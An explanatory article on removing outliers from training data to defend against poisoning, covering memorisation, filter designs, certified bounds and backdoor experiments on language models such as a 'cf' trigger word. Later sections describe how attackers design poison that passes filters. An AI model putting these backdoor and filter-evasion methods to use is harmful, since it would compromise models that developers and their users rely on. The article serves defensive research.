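# Removing outliers from training data as a defence, and its side effects on poisoning, evasion and privacy

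## What is an outlier, and what is the tail of a dataset?

Outlier removal is a defence in which a machine learning developer scores every training record for how unusual it is, deletes the records with the highest scores, and trains the model on the rest. The usual aim is to remove records that an attacker has planted. But not all unusual records are planted, and some are the only examples the model will get of something rare, so deleting them can make it less accurate. It can also change how easily an attacker can fool the trained model or find out whose data went into it.

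Most of the models discussed here are classifiers trained by supervised learning, which means they learn from labelled records. Each record pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label naming its class. For each input, the model outputs a probability for every class. The training algorithm computes the loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between those probabilities and the label, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. After many passes over the training set, the developer measures accuracy on a test set that was not used in training. This procedure does not check whether a label is correct or whether a record belongs in the data.

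CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for this kind of research, holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. All are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers have checked its labels unusually closely, so it is well suited to studying which images a filter flags.

### Five kinds of record that a filter may flag

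An outlier is a training record that a stated score ranks as unusual compared with the rest of the data. *ECOD* (2022), a statistical method, treats outliers as rare events in thinly populated parts of a distribution and estimates, for each record, the probability of drawing one at least as extreme. Neural network researchers more often score a record by the model's behaviour on it, such as the probability the model assigns to the record's label. A filter combines a score with a threshold. The score is a single number per record, and a high score can have at least five different causes.

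The simplest cause of an outlier is a wrong label, such as a photograph of an automobile labelled "truck". *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) uses that pair as its example of a realistic mistake in CIFAR-10, since a person is more likely to mistake a car for a truck than for a dog. The picture itself is ordinary, so the best treatment is to correct the label, or to delete the record if nobody can.

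A record may also come from another distribution. Seedat and colleagues created outliers of this kind by swapping some CIFAR-10 images for handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard dataset. A handwritten digit isn't an unusual example of a frog or any other CIFAR-10 class, so a developer can delete it without loss.

Rare but correct records can get equally high scores but need the opposite treatment. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) shows a picture taken from the pilot's seat of an airplane, looking out at the runway with part of the nose in view. "Airplane" is the right label, and would be in CIFAR-10 too, but few other airplane pictures look like it. Seedat and colleagues distinguish this case from the handwritten digit by probability. The process that produced the dataset would occasionally produce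 a cockpit view but would never produce the digit. They advise against discarding rare but correct records by default and suggest that a developer may need to collect more of them.

People also disagree about what some pictures show. Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 for each, now known as CIFAR-10H. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023), a later analysis of those votes, includes one picture that the majority correctly called a cat although the votes were spread, and another officially labelled "deer" on which the annotators did not agree at all. A developer should keep the cat picture, ideally with the spread of votes as its label, so that the model learns to be unsure about it. The case for keeping the deer picture is weaker. If nobody can see a deer in it, it probably teaches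 a model little about deer, although deleting it won't achieve much either.

The filter is meant to remove planted records. An attacker might take photographs of horses, paste a small white square into the corner of each, label them "airplane" and add them to the training set. A developer should delete every one. But a score that compares pictures with labels will rank a doctored photograph about the same as an innocent labelling mistake, and this causes most of the problems with outlier removal.

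The mix of these kinds depends on the filter. Northcutt and colleagues measured it for a filter designed to find wrong labels. For each image, the filter takes the model's probability for the given label, subtracts the highest probability for any other class, and flags the images with the lowest results. It flagged 275 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Five paid workers then looked at each one, and the researchers counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers saw it in the image. By that standard, 221 of the 275 labels were correct. Of the other 54 images, the workers agreed on the filter's suggested label for only 18. They reached no majority on 32, and agreed that neither label fitted the remaining 4.

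So a developer who deleted everything on that list would have thrown away four correctly labelled images for each bad one. The same filter did better on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, where 2,916 of 5,440 flagged images had label errors. Of these, 1,428 had a clear replacement label, while in 597 the workers saw both the given class and the suggested one. These are unpoisoned test sets, so the proportions won't carry over directly to a training set under attack, but they do suggest that a flag alone is weak evidence that a record is bad.

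A filter built on model confidence will miss many of the images that people find ambiguous. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared their answers with the human votes in CIFAR-10H. All eight models agreed on 83.5% of the test images, while the human annotators all agreed on only 35.7%. The human figure overstates how ambiguous the dataset is, because about 51 people voted on each image and one careless click is enough to break unanimity. Still, the dissenting votes followed a pattern, with people confusing cats with dogs and deer with horses. Across CIFAR-10H and a dataset of facial expressions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was weak to moderate, between 0.24 and 0.55.

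Seedat and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of scores, testing 13 of them in more than 14,000 set-ups, mostly on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They did not include ambiguous or planted records. The scores were good at finding labels changed at random and images from an unrelated dataset. They were much worse at finding rare but correct records and plausible labelling mistakes, like the automobile filed under "truck". This makes it harder to pick out the rare, correct records to protect them. Seedat and colleagues also warn that a developer cannot use any of these methods to find out which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

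### Memorisation

One score matters more than the others here, because it also turns up in explanations of the side effects. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how strongly a training algorithm memorises a record as

$$\text{mem} = P(\text{right label} \mid \text{record in training}) - P(\text{right label} \mid \text{record left out}).$$

"Right label" means the label the record carries, even if it is false. The probabilities account for chance in training. A neural network starts from random parameters, so training on the same data yields a slightly different model each time.

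If 95 of every 100 models trained with the cockpit photograph call it an airplane, but only 20 of every 100 trained without it do, its memorisation is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An ordinary side view of an airplane might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because models can learn the same thing from thousands of similar pictures. Feldman gives 0.5 as an example threshold for calling a label memorised, and the cockpit photograph is well above it.

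Models trained with the automobile labelled "truck" might answer "truck" for it 90% of the time, and models trained without it 5% of the time, which gives a memorisation score of 0.85. A filter that deletes the most memorised records first would remove the mislabelled automobile, and the cockpit view soon after. No threshold on this score removes mislabelled records and keeps rare, correctly labelled ones. This difficulty is central to Feldman's long-tail theory, which holds that a model must memorise rare records to do well on rare inputs.

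Memorisation also depends on what else is in the data. If an attacker plants 200 nearly identical doctored horse images, leaving out one of them changes very little, because the other 199 still teach the model to answer "airplane". Each of the 200 would then have a memorisation score close to zero. A high score picks out records that have few others like them, so an attacker can avoid one by planting many similar records.

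Measuring memorisation exactly is impractical for most datasets. With 50,000 records, leaving each one out in turn and retraining often enough to get a steady estimate would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For every record, they then compared the models that had trained on it with the models that had not. With 4,000 models, roughly 2,800 will have trained on any given record and 1,200 will not, so the same models can be used to estimate memorisation for every record. However, the estimate describes training on a somewhat smaller dataset.

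On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of the training records had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Among the high-scoring records, they found unusual but valid pictures, mislabelled ones, and pictures that showed nothing recognisable of their class. Memorisation mattered far less on MNIST, where each class has plenty of examples that look much alike.

### Three ways to count a tail

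The tail of a dataset is its rare part. Researchers count it in three ways, often without saying which.

One way to measure a dataset's tail is to count the records in each class. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) use this approach in *SoK*, a survey of how defences against one risk affect other risks. A dataset has no tail if all its classes are the same size, and a long one if many classes have far fewer records than the biggest. By this measure, CIFAR-10 has no tail, because each of its ten classes has 5,000 training images.

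Feldman counts records per subpopulation, meaning a group of similar records within a class. The class "bird" includes many species, and each species appears in close-up, among leaves or against the sky. A dataset may contain hundreds of examples of one such group and only one of another. It can therefore have a long tail of rare subpopulations even if its classes are perfectly equal in size, and CIFAR-10 may well be such a dataset. Nobody can count subpopulations without extra annotations, and even those may not help much, because the groups that matter come from the learning algorithm's own representation of the data and need not match anything a person would name.

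The remaining way is to consider records individually rather than in groups. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, developed five scores that each place a record on a scale from well represented to outlier. The tail is the outlier end of the scale, and its size depends on the choice of score and cutoff. With memorisation as the score and a cutoff of 0.3, about 32% of ImageNet's training set would be in the tail.

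Small classes and rare records are easy to confuse. Duddu and colleagues define tail length by class, yet they also use it to explain why models memorise individual outliers. They acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a record from a small class need not belong to a minority group. A rare record can also belong to a large class, such as a cockpit view in what may be the largest class.

The distinction matters because outlier removal can shorten the tail by one measure and lengthen it by another. For example, a dataset might have a head class (a common one) with 5,000 records and a tail class with 50. A filter removes 5% of the head class, which is 250 records, and 40% of the tail class, which is 20. These rates are invented, but it is realistic for the tail class to lose a larger share. A record with few others like it tends to score as unusual, and Duddu and colleagues cite earlier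 work in which filters flagged minority records too often. The filter has deleted only 5.3% of the dataset (270 of 5,050 records), leaving 4,750 records in the head class and 30 in the tail class.

Suppose also that the tail class had 30 daytime pictures and 20 night pictures, that the 20 deleted pictures were the night ones, and that every group in the head class was larger than either of these groups.

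| What is counted | Before removal | After removal | Tail appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-class records per tail-class record | 100 | about 158 | longer |
| Records in the smallest subpopulation present | 20 (night) | 30 (day) | shorter |
| Individual records above the filter's threshold | 270 | 0 | shorter |

Someone who checked only the individual scores would report success, even though the imbalance between the classes has grown by more than half. The figure for subpopulations is misleading, because it improves only by dropping a group with no records left from the count. The model will still be given night pictures in use, despite having trained on none. If the filter had spread its deletions evenly over the tail class, taking 12 day pictures and 8 night ones, the smallest group would have shrunk from 20 to 12 and the tail by subpopulation would have grown instead.

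The zero in the table may also change if the data is scored again, because each score depends on the rest of the data. Each of the 30 remaining pictures in the tail class now has fewer others like it, so some of them could cross the threshold.

### Poisoning, evasion and membership inference

Poisoning means adding or altering training records to change what a model learns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was meant to learn from its conversations with users, but it learned offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as a case of poisoning outside the laboratory. Some poisoning attacks try to lower a model's overall accuracy, while others target a few chosen inputs.

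A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger appears. The doctored horses would create a backdoor triggered by the white square. If the attack works, the model classifies ordinary pictures as well as ever but labels almost any picture containing the square as an airplane. Researchers measure such an attack by its success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's output.

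Evasion takes place after training and doesn't change the model. The attacker changes an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. In experiments, researchers normally cap the size of the change, and the attacker searches within that limit for the change that raises the model's loss the most.

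Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training set. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients who all have the same disease, and an attacker holds one person's record. If the model is far more confident about that record than it usually is about records it wasn't trained on, the attacker can guess that the person was in the data and therefore has the disease. Memorisation makes this attack easier. If a model gets a record right 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, a right answer strongly suggests that the record was in the training set.

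Differential privacy puts a ceiling on that difference. It is a guarantee about the training algorithm, $M$, which takes a dataset and returns a model. The guarantee holds with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and for any set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

This means that adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. In the cockpit photograph example, suppose $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ is negligible, and models trained without the photograph recognise the airplane 20% of the time. Models trained with it can then recognise the airplane at most $e \times 0.20$, or about 54%, of the time. Memorisation of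 the photograph is therefore at most about 0.34, which rules out the earlier value of 0.75. Developers usually provide this guarantee by adding carefully measured noise to the parameter updates during training, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

Researchers suspect that poisoning, evasion and membership inference get easier as the tail grows, because a model memorises a rare record when it has few similar ones to learn from. Poisoning would be easier because planted records are harder to spot among the rare ones. Evasion would be easier because memorised records lie close to the boundary between classes, where a small change can move them across it. Membership inference would be easier because the model's output reveals more about whether a rare record was in the training set. Duddu and colleagues, who gathered these links into one framework, describe them as correlations and leave causes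 to later work.

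## How does outlier removal stop poisoning?

An attacker who controls only a few training records needs each of them to have a large effect. A planted record that closely resembles the genuine ones adds little to what the model learns from them, so an effective one usually differs from them somehow. Outlier removal relies on that difference. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe a version in which the developer fits a detector to the training set, for example by computing the average record of each class, and then uses it to score the records.

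The threshold is often set to delete a fixed share of the data. Koh and colleagues delete the highest-scoring 5% of each class and let the attacker plant up to 3 records for every 100 genuine ones. With 10,000 genuine records and 300 planted ones, the filter deletes 515 of the 10,300. Even if every planted record scored higher than every genuine one, 215 of the deleted records would be genuine. Without an attack, the filter would delete 500 records, all of them genuine.

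### Scores based on distance, loss and neighbours

A score works on a record's features, the numbers that describe it. These may be pixel brightnesses, word counts or the values in one of a neural network's later layers. Let $x$ stand for the features, $y$ for the label, and $\mu_y$ for the average of all records with that label, known as the class centre. The simplest score is the distance between the two:

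$$s_{\text{sphere}} = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2 .$$

The sphere filter keeps only the records that lie inside a sphere around the class centre. It assumes that genuine records cluster around one centre and that straying from it is equally suspicious in every direction.

The slab filter measures departures only along the line between the two class centres, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$:

$$s_{\text{slab}} = \lvert (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y) \rvert .$$

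The slab filter assumes that only the direction separating the classes matters. Suppose the class centres are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and consider two records from the class centred on (0, 0). The record at (0, 6) has a sphere score of 6 but a slab score of 0, because it is displaced at right angles to the line between the centres. The record at (4, 0) has a sphere score of only 4 but a slab score of 10 × 4 = 40. The sphere filter would delete the record at (0, 6) first. The slab filter would start with the one at (4, 0), which is more likely to shift the boundary between the classes.

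A loss filter removes the records that a model fits poorly. The developer trains the model on all the data, including the planted records, and scores each record by the model's loss on it. This assumes that the model will fit genuine records better than planted ones. That may be true early in training, when the model has learned only the most common patterns, but it often stops being true once the model has learned the backdoor.

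A nearest-neighbour filter scores a record by its distance to the $k$-th closest other record. Koh and colleagues used $k = 5$ in their experiments. The filter is based on the assumption that genuine records have close neighbours and planted ones don't. It is the most direct test of rarity, and the cockpit photograph would get a high score. An attacker can defeat the filter by planting more than $k$ near-copies, which are then one another's close neighbours.

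The last of the five filters that Koh and colleagues study uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the directions in which a dataset varies most. If the columns of $V$ are the top few of those directions, the score is the length of whatever they leave unexplained:

$$s_{\text{SVD}} = \lVert (I - VV^\top)x \rVert_2 .$$

Here the assumption is that genuine data varies in a few main directions, while planted records stick out in others.

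### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same decomposition the other way round. They score a record by how far it lies *along* the top direction, and they compute that direction from a trained network's features. For each class, the score is

$$s_{\text{spectral}} = \big( (R(x) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2 ,$$

where $R(x)$ is the record's feature vector in a late layer of the network, $\bar{R}$ is the class average and $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most.

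Planted records end up along that direction because of what the network learns from them. If an attacker adds horses with a white square in the corner to the airplane class, the square predicts the label "airplane" perfectly, so training strengthens the network's response to it. By the later layers, the biggest difference within the class may well be between the pictures with the square and those without. The square is a tiny detail in the raw pixels, and Tran and colleagues' method failed when they applied it to them.

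They also prove when the method works. Let $\alpha$ be the planted share of the class, $\Delta$ the distance between the average genuine record and the average planted one, and $\sigma^2$ a ceiling on the variance within either group in any direction. The gap between the groups adds variance of $\alpha(1-\alpha)\Delta^2$ along the line joining them. Once this is large enough compared with $\sigma^2$, the top direction $v$ has to point roughly along that line. A sufficient condition is

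$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\alpha} .$$

Detection is certain only if the gap between planted and genuine records is at least 7.7 times $\sigma$ when 10% of the class is planted, or about 11 times $\sigma$ when 5% is. A smaller planted group therefore has to be further from the genuine records. The nearest-neighbour filter has the opposite weakness, since it misses large groups.

The experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but they show the method at its best. Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 images in one CIFAR-10 class, each with a small mark as the trigger, and trained a standard image network. With 500 planted images, attack success rates were about 90% or higher. After filtering and retraining, nearly all the rates were within about one percentage point of those for a model trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. In the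 worst case the filter missed 57 of 250 planted images, but the retrained model gave the attacker's output on 2% of triggered images. A filter can therefore work without catching every planted record, provided the few that remain are too weak to create a backdoor.

The method also deletes many genuine records, which these accuracy figures do not show. The developer must guess an upper limit on the number of planted records, and the algorithm then deletes one and a half times that many from every class, because the developer does not know which class the attacker has chosen. With a limit of 500, it deletes 750 records from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 records are genuine.

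The proof doesn't require the smaller group to be malicious, so a rare subpopulation whose features lie far enough from the class average would meet the same condition. Tran and colleagues tested a mixed class by merging cats and dogs into "pets", and the filter still removed every planted image. But cats and dogs each made up about half of that class, so the test doesn't show what happens to a rare group.

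### The same idea applied to model updates

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of a model on their own data. Each participant sends its parameter changes, called an update, to a central server, which averages the updates. The server never receives the training records, so it can't check them for outliers, but it can look for unusual updates. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a few extreme updates can't change much.

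Suppose five participants propose changing one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The average is 2.8, mostly because of the participant who proposed 10. The median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives about 1.03. Krum, another well-known rule, is a nearest-neighbour filter that compares whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

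These rules assume that most participants are honest and that honest participants send similar updates. An honest hospital that treats an unusual group of patients may send an unusual update, and the server would then ignore all of that hospital's records instead of a few. Federated learning can also use filters that score individual records. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes a spectral score for each record in a class and flags records whose scores are well above the average.

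### A guarantee for filters fixed in advance

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) instead calculates a limit on the damage any attack could do. The calculation starts with the feasible set, $F$, which contains every possible record the filter would accept. The attacker may add any records, up to a share $\alpha$ of the number of genuine ones, but only those in $F$ reach the training algorithm.

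For any model with parameters $\theta$, they define

$$U(\theta) = \text{average loss on genuine records} + \alpha \times \text{highest loss on any record in } F .$$

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.02 on the genuine records and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything in $F$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, then $U$ is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Whatever the attacker plants, this model's total loss, divided by the number of genuine records, is at most 0.08. Training minimises total loss, so the trained model's total is no higher. Because loss is never negative, the planted records can't reduce that total, so the trained model's average loss on the genuine records alone is also at most 0.08. Any $\theta$ gives a valid limit, so the developer searches for the one that gives the lowest.

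Steinhardt and colleagues run this search with an algorithm that repeatedly finds the acceptable record with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. The records it finds make up an attack, whose effect can be compared with the limit. On the two image datasets they tried, the attack's training loss came very close to the limit, so the limit did not greatly overstate the loss an attack could cause there.

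The argument depends on $F$ not changing. If the developer fixes the filter before the attacker acts, the worst acceptable record for a given model is the same whatever the attacker plants. But if the developer computes the class centres from the poisoned data, planted records can shift a centre towards them, rotate the slab and bring previously excluded records inside $F$. Steinhardt and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on linear classifiers, using the sphere and slab filters together. The fixed version used the true class centres, which no real developer knows.

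| Dataset | Error without poisoning | Fixed filter | Filter computed from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 (13,007 images) | 1% | at most 4% in any attack tried, with 30% poison; guaranteed limit 7% | 40% with 30% poison |
| Dogfish, dogs and fish (1,800 images) | 1% | at most 4% in any attack tried, with 30% poison; guaranteed limit 10% | 22% with 30% poison |
| IMDB, film reviews (25,000 texts) | 12% | 23% with 3% poison | not tested |

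The image datasets are hard to attack through a fixed filter because their classes are far apart compared with the spread within each class. The film reviews have 89,527 word-count features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to build harmful records that stay close to the class centre. Enron, a dataset of spam and ordinary email, was also much easier to attack than the images. With a filter computed from the data, the digits were still safe when the attacker added up to 5% poisoned data, so the 40% error in the table comes from an attacker with far more access than most would have.

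The guarantee relies on two approximations, that the loss on genuine training records is close to the loss on new ones and that deleting genuine outliers barely changes the model. The second lets Steinhardt and colleagues calculate as if the filter deleted only planted records. But the thresholds in their illustration exclude 30% of the genuine data, which makes this approximation harder to accept, and Feldman's long-tail theory gives another reason to doubt it. The guarantee therefore limits the harm an attacker can do but leaves out any harm done by the filter itself. It also requires a convex loss, meaning one with no misleading local minima, which rules out neural networks. Because the calculation uses clean data, it is a tool for comparing filters at the design stage.

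A developer can approximate a fixed filter by fitting a filter to a small set of trusted records. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies sphere and slab filters built this way, where the attacker knows the filter's exact settings but cannot change them. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested the approach on a spam classifier. Adding 20% poison raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With a nearest-neighbour filter fitted to trusted emails, the error was between 11.4% and 11.7% at every level of poisoning they tried.

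That result is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the attack maximised damage without trying to resemble real email. Paudice and colleagues found that a cruder attack, which flips the labels of genuine records, was much harder to detect. Second, they used 200 trusted emails to protect a training set of 200, and a developer with that many trusted emails could have trained on them instead. The method makes more sense when the trusted set is a small fraction of the data, as they intend in practice.

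### Deleting odd words from text

Poisoning a language model can take very few records. In *AMULET*, which presents a software library for testing how defences affect different risks, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) attacked Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters. They adapted the model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. The training data was SST-2, a standard set of 67,349 such sentences. To plant a record, they inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position in a sentence and gave the sentence the attacker's chosen label. With 67 planted records, or 0.1% of the data, the attack success rate was about 98%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences hardly changed. With six planted records, the success rate averaged 19% and ranged from 2% to 34% between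 runs.

Waheed and colleagues then applied ONION, a defence that removes suspicious words, to both the training data and the test inputs. ONION removes a word if deleting it greatly lowers the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The attack success rate fell to between 7% and 8% at every level of poisoning, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

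ONION removed the trigger word "cf" from every test input that contained it, so the remaining 7% to 8% attack success rate probably has little to do with the backdoor. The model misclassified 6% to 7% of ordinary sentences after the same cleaning, and some of those mistakes happened to match the attacker's chosen label.

ONION deletes odd words rather than whole records. All 67,349 sentences stay in the training set, so the experiment doesn't measure the effects of removing records. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi language models, likewise distinguishes deleting suspicious words, which it classes as filtering at the time of use, from removing poisoned records before retraining. *AMULET* includes a filter that deletes whole records based on how much each one helps predictions on other data, but Waheed and colleagues report using it to study model theft, not poisoning.

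ONION's success also seems to depend heavily on the task. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. In 11 of the 16 combinations the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and accuracy usually fell by 10 percentage points or more. ONION predictably failed when the trigger was a biblical writing style, because then no single word is out of place. But it also failed on three of the four datasets when the trigger was a nonsense word, which it handled perfectly in the *AMULET* experiment. This may be because the *AMULET* experiment cleaned the training data as well as the inputs, whereas *GradSentry* describes ONION as a defence applied to inputs.

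### Why a large group of planted records stops looking unusual

Waheed and colleagues also tested differentially private training against the same attack. This method limits the size of each record's gradient (the parameter change that would best reduce the loss on that record) and then adds random noise. Because this limits the influence of any one record, it should also limit the influence of a planted one. The table gives the attack success rates.

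| Planted records | No defence | ONION | Private training, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Private training, $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17–19% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 67 | 98–99% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | about 100% | 8.1% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 8.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

Private training suppressed the backdoor when the data contained 67 planted records but had almost no effect when it contained 3,367, so testing only one level of poisoning would have led to the wrong conclusion about the defence. Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 8$ and by up to 7.6 points at $\varepsilon = 1$.

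This happens because the method caps each record's push on the parameters separately and scales the noise to hide a single push. The planted records all connect "cf" with one label, so they push in nearly the same direction. Fifty times as many planted records push about fifty times as hard, while the noise stays the same. By then they make up 5% of the data, and the model learns them as it would any other common pattern.

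The formal guarantee also weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. The ceiling of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for one record becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$ for $k$ records. Waheed and colleagues connect their results to this decay, but for 67 records at $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is already $e^{67}$, or about $10^{29}$, which is too large to rule anything out. The guarantee therefore can't explain why the defence worked against 67 records. It probably worked because of the practical effect of the limit and the noise. Waheed and colleagues also cite earlier work on smaller models that attributed the benefit to the limit alone.

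Filters that delete records run into a similar problem when there are many similar planted records, because each one has close neighbours. If the group is big enough, it also moves the class centre towards itself, and the model learns it well enough for the loss to be low. Memorisation scores also fall, as they did with the 200 doctored horses. The spectral score is an exception because it relies on a direction that many records share. It works better as the group grows, at least until the planted records start to outnumber the genuine ones.

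### Recent tests on language-model training data

Most tests of record filters from 2025 and 2026 involve fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset. The results depend mainly on what the filter measures.

Filters that look for strange text can catch crude poison but miss poison that reads normally. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted undisguised records in the much larger dataset used for a model's initial training, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. But *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) used fluent planted responses with an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for genuine ones, so a filter that deletes high-perplexity records would delete genuine responses first.

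*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted records into 5,040 genuine mathematics problems with answers. The planted records looked like ordinary problems, but they made the model more likely to repeat other contributors' training data. The paper tested three anomaly detectors for text, each applied to the questions, the answers and both together, as well as a language model asked to judge each record. Half of these ten set-ups found no planted records. The best overall caught 39% of them, and nearly two-thirds of the records it flagged were genuine.

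Loss does no better as an outlier score. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) trained a model to refuse requests on topics the attacker chose, using 10,000 records, 1% of them planted. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the planted records, about as many as deleting half at random would. Refusing is easy to learn, so the loss on the planted records was not especially high.

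*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who hides poison in training data meant to improve benchmark scores. A loss filter, which treats high-loss records as suspect, ranked the records almost exactly backwards. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted record scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on three datasets, while a useless filter gets 0.5. Nearly every planted record had a lower loss than nearly every genuine one. Deleting the lowest-loss records would have caught almost all of the poison, but a developer would have had to know in advance to reverse the filter. On other data, the reversed filter would mostly delete ordinary, well-learned examples.

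The best recent results come from filters that examine what a record does to the model. Zhao and colleagues compute each record's gradient in the model's final layer and measure how many directions it is spread over. They take the 16 largest singular values, which give the strength of the gradient in its main directions, and convert them into shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$ that add up to 1. The score is their normalised entropy,

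$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j ,$$

which is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Their reasoning is that a genuine record mostly reinforces what the model can already do, while a planted one must also teach it to connect the trigger with the attacker's output, which spreads the gradient more widely. The method scores each record separately, so it doesn't need planted records to be rare. It sets the threshold at the dip between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups.

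With 10% of the data poisoned, the entropy filter found every planted record in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and retraining on the remaining data brought the attack success rate to zero. Two older filters that group records into clusters reduced the attack success rate almost as much. One of them, GraCeFul, missed about one in nine planted records on one dataset, but the attack still never succeeded after retraining. The clusters became unreliable once more than half of the data was planted, while the entropy filter still found every planted record when 90% was.

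The filters differed far more in how much genuine data they deleted. The published detection accuracy scores imply that GraCeFul deleted almost none. CUBE, the other clustering filter, deleted roughly one to four genuine records for every planted one. The entropy filter was precise on three datasets, but on the fourth more than 40% of the records it deleted were genuine. These losses barely reduced the model's accuracy. With CUBE, accuracy fell by about two percentage points on a dataset where around three-quarters of the deleted records were genuine, although an average over the whole test set is a poor measure of accuracy on rare inputs.

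These attacks may also have been unusually easy to find. Every planted answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link, so all of them pushed the final layer towards the same unusual words. Poison without a fixed phrase is probably harder to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested an attack of this kind, which uses training data written by another model to make the trained model mention a subject the attacker chose. The study tested the attack against filters including spectral signatures, its later refinement SPECTRE, a clustering filter and a general-purpose outlier detector, and concluded that poisoning can survive defences of this type.

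## How do attackers get past the filter or exploit it?

Many poisoning attacks aren't designed to look normal, and filters work well against them. Koh and colleagues tried several such attacks against their five filters (sphere, slab, loss, nearest-neighbour and SVD), and the filters stopped them all. The researchers then designed three attacks that take the filters into account. On two text datasets, these sharply raised the model's error whichever of the five filters the developer used.

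### Poison designed to pass

An attacker who knows the filter can treat it as a constraint. Let $D_c$ be the genuine records, $D_p$ the planted ones, $\alpha$ the number of planted records per genuine one, and $F$ the set of records the filter accepts. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{D_p}\ \text{test error of } \hat\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \alpha |D_c|, \quad D_p \subseteq F ,$$

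where $\hat\theta$ is the model the developer gets by training on $D_c$ and $D_p$ together. The solution is the most harmful set of records that the filter will accept in full.

Solving this exactly is impractical because a planted record affects the test error only through training, so the attacker would have to retrain the model to measure the effect of moving one record slightly. The first of the three attacks estimates this effect instead. It moves each planted record in the direction that seems to increase the test error most, then moves it back into $F$ if it has left.

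The other two attacks start by choosing a model that makes many test errors but still fits the genuine training data fairly well. They then look for acceptable records that would lead training towards it. The attacker also requires every planted record to have a low loss under the chosen model, so if the attack works, the developer's model will fit the poison well and the loss filter won't remove it. Choosing the model first can save a lot of time. To reach 17% error on the Enron spam data, the first attack took 286 minutes and the fastest one took 27 seconds.

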